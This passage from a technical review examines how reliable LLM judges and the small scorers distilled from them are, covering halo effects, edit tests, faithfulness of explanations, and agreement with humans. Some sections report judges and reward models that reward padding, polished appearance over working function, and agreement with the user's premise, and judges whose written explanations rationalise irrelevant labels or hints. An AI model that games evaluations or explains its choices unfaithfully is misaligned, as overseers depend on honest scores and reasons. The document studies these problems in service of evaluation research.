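Here $f_{ij}$ is the sub-score of answer $i$ on criterion $j$, $o_i$ is the overall score, and $\beta_j$ are the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in overall scores that the sub-scores explain. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues call this share *schematic adherence* in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). They also fit a version with squares and products of the sub-scores, which allows for rules such as an extra penalty for failing two criteria at once, and use the higher of the two $R^2$ values.

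The test used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale.

| Judge | Linear R² | R² with squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
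| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

Schematic adherence therefore ranged from 0.10 to 0.74. A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), uses $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ to measure a judge's bias. Calling this bias seems too strong, because unstated criteria are only one possible cause of a low $R^2$.

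The judge may also change the weights from question to question. The 2025 study prompted judges to do this, and a single regression for all questions can't reproduce it. Suppose the overall verdict equals the correctness score on half the questions and the style score on the other half. If the two sub-scores have the same spread and no correlation, $R^2$ is only 0.5, although the judge is following the rubric perfectly. If their correlation is 0.93, $R^2$ is about 0.97, because it hardly matters which one the judge uses. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. If those also hold for single verdicts, changing weights explain very little of the result.

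Failed replies explain some of it. The program recorded a tie when it couldn't extract a verdict. This happened to 13–17% of DeepSeek's sub-scores in these tests and to fewer than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. Even 17% is too few to account for 90% of the variance.

That leaves random noise and unstated criteria, which repeated runs can separate. Let $E$ be the variance that the sub-scores explain, $U$ the stable variance that they don't, and $N$ the variance between runs on the same answer. If the developer averages $k$ runs, and the sub-scores themselves are stable, then

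$$R^2_k = \frac{E}{E + U + N/k}$$

Suppose $R^2$ is 0.5 for single runs. If noise makes up 40% of the variance and unstated criteria 10%, averaging eight runs raises $R^2$ to 0.77. If noise makes up 10% and unstated criteria 40%, averaging raises it only to 0.55.

The 2025 study doesn't include this test, but it reports a related result. When the team converted GPT-4o-mini's verdicts into one rating per model, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in overall ratings. The team interprets this as a sign that the ranking method hides uncertainty. The percentage would also be high if much of the unexplained variance were noise, which averages out over 500 questions. The result is weak evidence either way, since the regression apparently fits six coefficients to about a dozen models.

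If a gap remains after averaging, the developer can search for missing criteria. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, do this for three judges and 27,734 pairs of answers:

1. They turn each answer into an embedding and take the difference between the two embeddings in a pair.
2. A small network breaks the differences down into 32 features.
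3. A language model describes each feature from its five strongest examples.
4. Another model checks each description against 100 more pairs.

Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed. One showed that the judges favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and accepting uncertainty, while people preferred the opposite. But the features predicted the judges' choices only modestly, scoring 0.61 to 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network trained to predict the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those 32 features had reliable descriptions, so a readable list of missing criteria will probably be incomplete.

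The regression is easier to interpret for a small scorer with a separate overall head. Such a scorer normally returns the same numbers for the same input, so the unexplained variance can't be random noise. If the total is computed from the sub-scores with fixed weights, $R^2$ is always 1, so the test is uninformative.

### Measuring halo

A high $R^2$ doesn't show that the judge assessed each criterion separately. A judge that gave every criterion the same score, based on one overall impression of the answer, would also have an $R^2$ of 1. This is an extreme case of *halo*, the tendency for one impression to influence every score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that psychologists have documented halo in human raters since 1920.

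Correlated sub-scores don't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often occur together. A student who organises an essay well usually has decent grammar too. Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 in a test where the answers came from models ranging from GPT-4 to a 125-million-parameter model released in 2022, so the more correct answer was probably also the more complete one.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tries to remove this genuine correlation before measuring halo. The audit was pre-registered, meaning that its hypotheses and analyses were fixed before data collection. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on five competencies. A statistical model then estimated the score to expect in each case:

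$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability of score level $k$, $\theta_n$ is the quality of essay $n$, $\alpha_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, and $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of competency $d$. The last two terms adjust for the run and for how hard each level is to reach. Subtracting the expected score from the actual one gives a *residual*. The measure of halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies, which is high if they usually rise and fall together. For example, if an essay's expected scores are 120 points for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both, then both residuals are 40.

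The average across judges was 0.26, with individual judges ranging from 0.15 (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) to 0.49 (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite). Despite this difference, Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite agreed with people about equally well. Their total scores had correlations of 0.51 and 0.50 with human totals. A developer who wants informative sub-scores should therefore compare judges on halo as well as agreement.

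It is less clear whether language models show more halo than people. In the planned comparison, trained raters of English essays had values of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on another, and the judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure by slightly more than the margin chosen in advance. But the judges and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, and the result reversed:

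| Essay set | Judges' halo | Two human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human figures rose although the human scores hadn't changed, probably because the second analysis estimated each essay's quality from a panel of mostly language models. A person who disagreed with that panel about an essay as a whole would differ from it on every trait, which looks like halo. The method can't fully separate halo from a difference of opinion, which also makes comparisons between judges less certain. Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved.

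### When the judge changes version

The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how average scores changed on the exam's 1,000-point scale, along with the halo of each version:

| Version change | Change in average score | Halo, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.15 → 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.22 → 0.22 |
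| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.25 → 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 → 0.16 |

All five changes in average score were larger than chance would explain, and agreement with human scores shifted in four of the five cases. The version tests didn't cover halo, but the differences for Nova and Llama are large. If a developer labelled half the training answers with Sonnet 4.5 and half with Sonnet 4.6, the small scorer would learn a mixture of two standards. Waiting can also be risky, since the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

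The simplest precaution is to label everything with one fixed version. If that isn't possible, the developer can have both versions score the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100. Calibrating each version against 100 human-scored essays removed the artificial drop between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, but adding a constant to the scores can't undo a change in halo.

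### Editing one quality at a time

Edits give more direct evidence of what a sub-score measures. The developer damages one quality, leaves the rest of the answer alone, and records how every sub-score changes. If $e_j$ is an edit that damages quality $j$, and $z_k$ is the sub-score on criterion $k$, the average fall over $N$ answers is

$$M_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_k(x_i) - z_k(e_j(x_i))\big]$$

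$M_{jk}$ should be large when $j$ and $k$ match and close to zero when they don't, unless the criteria overlap. The test also works in reverse. In the answer about ice, replacing the air bubbles with the open crystal structure should raise the crystal sub-score and leave density and length unchanged.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran a test of this kind on 1,000 texts, with 18 types of edit and 11 criteria. Here are some of the average falls in GPT-3.5's scores:

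| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

A factual conflict lowered the grammar score by 2.78 points even though the grammar was fine, while putting the sentences in the wrong order barely affected the coherence score. Bad edits don't seem to be the main cause of these mismatches, since human annotators given detailed definitions agreed with the expected pattern of which criteria each edit should affect 94.4% of the time. GPT-4 was better at detecting relevant damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage.

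Those judges are old, but newer ones still miss relevant changes. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after editing the claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made the claim broader, such as by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or more confident, such as by removing a "may". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not change it, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should. Making a claim broader changed the verdict more often than making it more confident, by 12 percentage points.

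Both figures are necessary because a sub-score that never changed would pass every test for irrelevant influences, and one that changed at random would appear sensitive.

### What the small scorer inherits

A small scorer learns the judge's consistent errors, including halo, so even a perfect student's scores for "completeness" and "correctness" would partly reflect the judge's general impression of the answer. A weak student could do worse by learning only that impression and returning it for every criterion. Suppose each of the judge's sub-scores combines one general impression with an independent part of its own, and any two sub-scores have a correlation of 0.8. The weak student would then explain 80% of the variance in each sub-score and have a correlation of 0.89 with the judge on every criterion, but its separate labels would be meaningless. The developer can detect this by testing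 whether the student scores an answer much higher on correctness than on completeness when the judge does.

There is some evidence that small models have this problem. Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter judge trained on data from GPT-4, did worst in Hu and colleagues' tests and barely distinguished between criteria. Its size, its training data or both could explain this, and the comparison doesn't show which.

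Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, examined the activations of 25 models with 0.13 to 10.3 billion parameters as they graded English test responses. A larger model edited 26 good responses to make them worse on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters checked the edits. The direction for each criterion was the average activations for the originals minus those for the edited versions. In the longer writing tasks, these directions were partly separate. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.49 between grammar and vocabulary and −0.10 between grammar and relevance of argument. In short answers, grammar and spelling were indistinguishable.

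The team then added these directions to the activations to see how the models' scores changed. For a response with damaged grammar, adding the grammar direction had almost the same effect as adding the vocabulary direction. The matching direction's advantage was only about 2% of the effect. A probe might therefore detect separate information about grammar in a model even if the model doesn't use it separately when scoring. The models weren't fine-tuned for grading, and each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs, so a trained small scorer might do better.

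In a concept bottleneck, preference labels can also pull the sub-scores towards qualities that their names don't cover, a problem known as *concept leakage*. When this happens, the sub-scores still explain the total perfectly. Laguna and colleagues warn about leakage, but their experiment did little to encourage it because they computed the overall preference labels from the same ten criteria. Real human preferences would be a harder test.

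The wording of a criterion can also influence its sub-score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a probe could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. Some of this predictability is legitimate, because demanding criteria are harder to meet. But a small scorer that reads criteria could learn to rely on how demanding they sound. A quick check is to give it blank or unrelated answers, which should score low on any criterion that requires particular content.

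### Reducing the overlap

The best-supported remedy is to have the large judge score each criterion in a separate request. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges and 125 essays, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Part of the fall may only reflect random errors that became independent between requests. Separate requests also don't fully solve the problem. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 confused criteria even though each prompt asked about only one.

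A developer can check whether separate requests are worth the cost by scoring a sample with all the criteria in one request, then again with a separate request for each criterion. Ideally, the verdict on a criterion should be the same whichever other criteria appear in the request, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that every added criterion creates more opportunities for interference, so long rubrics probably need this check most.

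Changing the instructions seems to help much less. Hu and colleagues told judges to consider only the given criterion, had them list problems before scoring, and had them check their own evaluations. None of these methods brought a large, consistent improvement.

The most promising addition to the small scorer's training data is pairs of answers that differ on only one criterion. If two answers have equally good grammar but only one is complete, the scorer can't predict both the grammar and completeness labels from a general impression. Similar edited pairs in RM-Distiller reduced a student model's reliance on style, but that student returned only one score, so the benefit for sub-scores is untested. The developer needs to check the labels on these pairs, because a judge that lowers the grammar score for a factual error will teach the small scorer to do the same.

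The developer can keep preference labels from influencing the sub-scores by training the sub-scores on criterion labels alone and freezing them before fitting the weights. This may make the total less accurate if the rubric leaves out something people care about. If the scores for two criteria still change together after every edit, merging the criteria and reporting one score is more honest.

### From a criterion to a passage

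Even a sub-score that passes all these tests shows only how an answer did on a criterion, not which part of the answer caused the score. The ice answer's 0.08 for crystal structure may come from its false claim about air bubbles or from its missing explanation of the crystal. The developer can check by removing the claim about bubbles and scoring the answer again. If the score stays at 0.08, the missing explanation is probably enough to account for it.

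Repeating this for every sentence takes one extra pass per sentence and can show which passages affect the sub-score, but not why. A scorer could return 0.08 whether it penalises the bubbles because the claim is false or because similar phrases appeared in low-scoring training answers.

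## What written explanations add and whether they can be trusted

A written explanation could help solve this problem by quoting the phrase about bubbles and stating what is wrong with it. But a judge can write a convincing reason that had little to do with the score. An explanation therefore needs two checks: whether its claims about the answer are right, and whether those claims are the reasons for the score.

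### What text adds to the numbers

Suppose the judge wrote this comment beside the ice answer's sub-scores:

> The answer gives trapped air bubbles as the reason ice floats. Clear ice has almost no bubbles and still floats, so they can't be the main cause. The writer should say that the molecules in ice sit in an open arrangement that takes up more space.

The comment identifies the faulty passage, offers a correction and gives a reason outside the rubric. It also gives the writer grounds for appeal, because anyone can check whether clear ice floats. A writer who sees only a score of 0.08 for crystal structure can ask for another grade but has nothing specific to dispute.

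Numbers are still better than written comments for some jobs, such as checking whether a model is improving. A developer can average the crystal sub-score over 10,000 answers, but someone would have to read or classify 10,000 comments to make the same check.

### Reasoning before the score and justification after it

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. Reasoning that comes before the score can therefore change it, while a justification that comes afterwards can't. With $x$ for the question and answer, $c$ for the reasoning, $s$ for the score and $e$ for the justification, the probabilities are

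$$P(c \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(s \mid x)\,P(e \mid x, s)$$

The earlier judge rated an answer 3 with probability 0.4 and 4 with probability 0.5. If it justifies its ratings afterwards, it will justify a 3 on some runs and a 4 on others. The ratings differ only by chance, but the justification will probably cite some quality of the answer.

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *R3*, trained small judges to write long reasoning, then a score, then a short explanation. They also trained versions without one of the two texts. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter judge picked the better answer:

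| Training text | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, score and explanation | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| No explanation | 83.1% | 90.2% |
| No reasoning | 71.2% | 82.6% |

Dropping the explanation made almost no difference, while dropping the reasoning lowered the RM-Bench score by 12.3 points. Training without reasoning left the model below the 81.5% it had scored before training, probably because it learned to answer immediately. The result shows that reasoning as a whole affects the verdict, but any particular reason in the text may have had no influence.

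### Explanations that follow irrelevant labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges' explanations by changing information that shouldn't matter. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries and explained each verdict in a few sentences. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither deserved to win. The team labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program. They also swapped the labels or replaced them with uninformative badges. The summaries stayed the same and the judges ran at their most deterministic setting, so any changes in the judges' output should come from the labels.

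Judges that first saw swapped labels changed 76–85% of their verdicts after being told the true ones. But the experiment had no control in which judges reconsidered with the same labels, and a judge choosing between two equal summaries might change its verdict whenever it is asked again.

The results for explanations are harder to interpret. The team compared embeddings of the explanations written with and without labels, using only cases where the verdict stayed the same. They define the change as

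$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{2}$$

and report values of about 0.75 to 0.81. By this formula, a value of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, meaning that the two texts point in largely opposite directions. That is hard to believe for two comments on the same summaries with the same verdict. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

A second test, in which the team padded one summary with redundant text, gave more believable numbers. The padding moved 4–11% of verdicts towards that summary, and 30–55% of explanations used language that matched the padding, for example by treating length as useful detail. Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first raised these figures to 9–14% and 48–70%, possibly because a list of criteria gives a judge more places to justify the same bias.

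Tapwal and colleagues had more success with a method that fixes the evidence first:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
2. It scores each summary from 0 to 5 using only those notes, which it can no longer change.
3. It adds up the scores and justifies the verdict by referring to the notes.

With this method, padding changed at most 2% of verdicts, and the share of explanations that matched it fell to 15–26%. But these judges called 82–94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, while judges with the simple prompt almost never did. A tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases, but it is also very stable. The method still needs to be tested on summaries that differ in quality.

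### Which reasoning steps matter

Reasoning that comes before an answer can also include steps that had no effect on it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this in Qwen3 models' solutions to maths problems. They cut each solution off after every step, had the model finish it 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the original final answer. A step's importance, which they call its *advantage*, is the change it makes to that probability:

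$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability before step $a$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability after it. In one solution, two steps mentioned a possible mistake. The first had no effect, but the second identified a sign error and increased the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

With 50 runs, the standard error is about 7 points for an estimate near 50% and about 10 points for the difference between two such estimates. The team therefore pooled neighbouring steps with similar probabilities. They counted a step as important if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 10 points. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps met this standard.

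Other language models then predicted, from the text alone, which steps were important. Random guessing scored an average precision of about 0.02. Because the labels contain noise, even a predictor given each step's true importance would score only about 0.6. The best judge without special training scored a ninth of that. Fine-tuned models reached 0.28–0.30 on solutions with wrong answers but at most 0.10 on solutions with right answers.

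Another of the team's tests is closer to a judge's work than these maths solutions are. Qwen3-1.7B read 100 accounts of everyday disputes and decided whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, and the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time. In most cases, the hint apparently determined the verdict before the reasoning began. A grading prompt that mentions another judge's score could have the same effect.

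A step can be logically essential and still have a measured advantage of zero if the model would work out the same intermediate result on almost every run. The measure shows which steps changed the outcome, which is what a reader wants to know when asking why an answer got its score.

### Agreement on the answer but not on the reason

A judge's reasons can be less reliable than its scores, as Beesetty (2026) found in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*. Developers often check the scores against people's and assume that the reasons are about as reliable. In the study, Claude Sonnet 5 examined twelve models' solutions to maths problems in eleven languages. It decided whether each answer was right and whether the model had failed in one particular way, by noticing a necessary detail and then dropping or misusing it. Native speakers judged 179 of the solutions and considered 142 of them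 wrong.

The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. On the cause of failure, the judge and the native speakers agreed 50.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.09.

| Raters | Question | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
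| Judge and first group of people | Is the answer right? | 0.93 |
| Judge and first group of people | Is this the cause of failure? | 0.09 |
| First and second groups of people | Is this the cause of failure? | 0.66 |
| Judge with the people's instructions and second group | Is this the cause of failure? | 0.64 |

The last two rows show that the category was usable and that most of the problem was the judge's prompt. The instructions given to people had a narrower definition, a different example and a plain yes/no question. Giving the judge the same instructions raised its kappa with the second group from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same solutions. Some of this agreement may come from the judge and the people sharing an example, but the improvement required only a change of prompt.

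Counting the causes was unreliable too. Half of the failures had evidence for more than one cause, and a program assigned each failure to the first cause that fitted. The share assigned to this cause ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order in which the program checked the causes. A developer who wants to count the reasons in judges' comments should therefore allow several reasons per answer.

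Some of the judge's explanations misidentified the cause of the error. In two problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that certain puppies had spots, which made the official answer impossible to reach. The judge marked 27 of the 32 solutions to these problems as dropping a detail, while the two groups of people marked 4 and 8. One person worked out that the translation was at fault.

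### Claims that a reader can check

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't give the real reason for the score. A reader can check the claim that ice floats because of trapped air, whether or not that claim lowered the sub-score to 0.08. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) take this view of medical reasoning in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, arguing that a false statement can mislead a reader regardless of its role in producing the answer.

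A judge's written explanations can be useful feedback on an answer, but they are weak evidence of how the judge chose its score. A judge that favours long answers, for example, is unlikely to mention length. Some comments are also much easier to check than others. A program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the answer, and a reader can check a specific factual claim, but a comment such as "lacks depth" is hard to verify. Asking the judge for a quotation and a specific fault therefore makes its explanations more useful, even if they still don't reflect the real reasons for the score.

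### Small scorers that keep the text

The simplest way to keep explanations is to train the small model to write the large judge's whole reply. The loss is again cross-entropy, summed over every token in the reply with equal weight. If a reply has 80 tokens of explanation and one token for the verdict, the verdict is one of 81 terms in the loss, so most of the training goes toward matching the explanation's wording.

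Prometheus (2023) was an early model of this kind, and its successor, Prometheus 2, could also compare pairs of answers. In Anugraha and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 had the highest rank correlation, 0.79, on a benchmark from the same project as some of its training data. On RM-Bench it scored 55.0%, not much better than guessing.

In *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether a generated image meets each requirement in its prompt, giving a yes or no and an explanation for each one. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 300,000 of these samples so that others could run the benchmark without paying for Gemini. Their model was more accurate on every type of requirement than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model of the same size that had not been trained on these samples. That comparison covers only the verdicts,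 so the explanations could be much better or worse than Gemini's.

The R3 judges are smaller and learned from far fewer examples:

1. The team chose 20,000 varied examples from 45 public sources and added a rubric where one was missing.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote reasoning, a score and a short explanation for each.
3. They kept the roughly 14,000 examples in which its score matched the existing label.
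4. For a smaller training set, they also removed examples that a 4-billion-parameter model got right five times out of five, which left about 4,000.

The table shows accuracy with the 14,000 examples. The last column is for deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source.

| Judge | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 74.0% | 81.8% | 75.9% |
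| Qwen3-4B, R3 training | 80.6% | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 81.5% | 88.7% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, R3 training | 84.0% | 89.6% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 78.8% | 89.3% | 60.4% |

Training helped the smaller student most. Both students beat their teacher on RM-Bench, perhaps because wrong scores were filtered out, but both became worse at checking summaries, the task where the teacher was weakest. The students also have to generate their reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, while a head needs only one pass.

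A *critique-then-score* reward model is a compromise between the two designs. One example is CLoud, which Ankner and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model first writes a critique $c$ of the answer, and a head then computes the score from the activations for the prompt, the answer and the critique together:

$$r = \eta^\top \phi(x, y, c)$$

The score is still a precise number that suits ranking and training, and the critique can influence it. But the head also receives the answer, so it could learn to ignore the critique. A developer can test this by substituting a critique of a different answer. If the score barely changes, the critique doesn't explain it. The score also varies when the critique changes between runs, so a stable score may require averaging the scores from several critiques.

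### When accuracy rises and reasoning gets worse

A student model can learn to give better answers while its explanations get worse. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. They then had another model, Kimi K2.6, check the student's reasoning step by step, with instructions to ignore style and confidence.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Teacher |
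|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, majority vote of 64 answers | 74.7% | 84.4% | – |
| Calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 | – |
| Steps with errors, according to Kimi | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with errors, according to a clinician | 27.4% | 40.7% | 2.4% |

The clinician checked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Other judge models gave different error rates, but all showed an increase. The student seems to have learned to write like an expert without learning enough medicine to get the details right. The increase was smaller for larger students, and a 32-billion-parameter model's error rate rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, made fewer errors after training, probably because it had more basic knowledge to gain.

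Choosing training examples by their final score doesn't remove the problem. On the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after training, its error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The R3 filter has the same weakness, since it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right score.

The study covered medical questions, and the team found limits to the effect when it checked school maths and science. But grading shares the main risk factor, which is a short answer that leaves the accompanying explanation largely unchecked. A developer who trains a small judge to write comments should therefore have people check a sample of them claim by claim, even if the scores look excellent.

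### Recovering reasons from a scorer that returns only numbers

Developers can also keep the fast scorer and look for its reasons afterwards. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, do this at OpenAI with a method called Argo, which searches for a rubric that makes a large judge reproduce a reward model's choices. Let $p$ be the reward model's probability that the first of two answers is better, and $q$ the judge's probability when it follows a candidate rubric. Argo tries to minimise the average of

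$$D = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If $p = 0.8$, $D$ is 0 for $q = 0.8$, 0.09 for $q = 0.6$ and 0.83 for $q = 0.2$. A language model writes candidate rubrics, the judge applies them to pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the rubrics that match best. The next prompt includes feedback on earlier attempts.

For a reward model trained on ordinary chat users' preferences, the rubrics reproduced about 76% of its choices on new pairs. One of the best rubrics rewarded concrete products such as code and lists, even when they contained small mistakes, and answers that accepted the user's premise. A rubric for a different reward model, trained on people's ratings of web pages, ranked appearance above function, and that model preferred an attractive page even though its buttons were broken.

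These are useful warnings, but a rubric that matches a model's choices may not describe their real cause. If long answers usually contain lists, a rubric that rewards lists could reproduce the choices of a model that rewards length. More accurate rubrics can also be less informative. For a reward model trained on expert preferences, accuracy improved as the rubrics dropped their explicit weights and caps and left the weighing to the judge. The developer of a small scorer trained on a large judge's scores already has the original rubric, so the most interesting part of Argo's output would be any criterion missing from that rubric.

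He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test proposed reasons for a reward model's scores by editing the answers. Their explainer is a small language model that takes two answers, marked to show which one the reward model scored higher, and suggests behaviours that might account for the difference. Another model then adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion is right, the first edit should raise the answer's score and the second should lower it. The team trained the explainer to prefer suggestions that pass both tests.

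On new pairs, 38–48% of its suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass. More than half of the explanations failed at least one test, although the edits may have caused some of these failures.

The suggestions helped repair the reward models. The team identified superficial behaviours, such as padding and needlessly formal wording, and added them to the worse answers in human preference pairs. Further training on these pairs raised one model's accuracy on a benchmark of misleading answers from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for only part of the gain. A stronger reward model improved by 1 point.

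The software library *reward-lens* looks inside the network instead. The final activations are the sum of what the input embedding and each component of the network contribute, so a linear head's score splits exactly into parts:

$$r = \eta^\top \phi_0 + \sum_k \eta^\top \phi_k + b$$

Here $\phi_0$ comes from the input embedding, $\phi_k$ from component $k$, and $b$ is a constant. A component's direct contribution can be very different from its causal effect, so this is not a complete explanation. To measure the effect, the library swaps a component's activations between a better and a worse answer and records how much the score changes. On one pair of answers, the last layer of a Skywork reward model made the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping part of the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points, because every later layer depends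 on it.

Across three qualities, the rank correlation between direct contribution and causal effect averaged −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These figures are rough because each test used only one pair of answers, but they don't support treating the largest contribution as the cause.

The name given to a direction in the activations can also be misleading. *reward-lens* derives directions for concepts such as confidence from contrasting examples and adds them to the activations. In the Skywork model, each unit of the confidence direction raised the score by 0.77 points, and each unit of the hedging direction raised it by 0.71. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so both directions probably also contain something more general that the model rewards. A developer should test such a label on edited answers before using it to explain a score.

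## Measuring agreement with the judge and with people

A developer can measure a small scorer's fidelity cheaply, because the large judge can grade as many test answers as the budget allows. Measuring validity requires people, so a developer might skip that step and infer validity from the scorer's agreement with a good judge. For yes/no verdicts, simple algebra shows how far that inference holds.

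### What fidelity implies about validity

Let $a$ be the share of verdicts on which the scorer agrees with the judge, and $b$ the share on which the judge agrees with people. With only two possible answers, the scorer agrees with people in two situations: when it matches the judge and the judge is right, and when it contradicts the judge and the judge is wrong. Let $x$ be the share of verdicts in the second situation. The scorer then spoils a correct verdict in $1-a-x$ of cases and copies a wrong one in $1-b-x$. Its agreement with people is whatever remains:

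$$c = 1 - (1-a-x) - (1-b-x) = a + b - 1 + 2x$$

The overlap $x$ is at least zero and at most the smaller of $1-a$ and $1-b$. Putting in these two extremes gives, when $a + b$ is at least 1,

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; c \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

If the two kinds of error are independent, then $x = (1-a)(1-b)$ and

$$c = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

For $a = b = 0.9$, the scorer's agreement with people can be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00, and it is 0.82 if the scorer's disagreements with the judge are independent of the judge's disagreements with people. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the scorer contradicts the judge on 100 and the judge contradicts people on 100. The scorer is wrong on 200 verdicts if these two sets don't overlap, and on none if they are identical, because it has then corrected every mistake the judge made.

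A scorer moves towards the upper limit if it averages out the judge's random errors, and towards the lower limit if it makes errors on answers the judge scored correctly. Fidelity is 0.9 in both cases. With perfect fidelity, $c$ equals $b$, so the scorer is exactly as good as the judge.

Correlations allow even more room. If the scorer's correlation with the judge is $r_1$ and the judge's with people is $r_2$, the scorer's correlation with people lies within

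$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

In the audit of Brazilian practice essays, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated at 0.51 with human totals. A scorer whose results correlated at 0.9 with Sonnet's could have a correlation with the human totals anywhere from 0.08 to 0.83.

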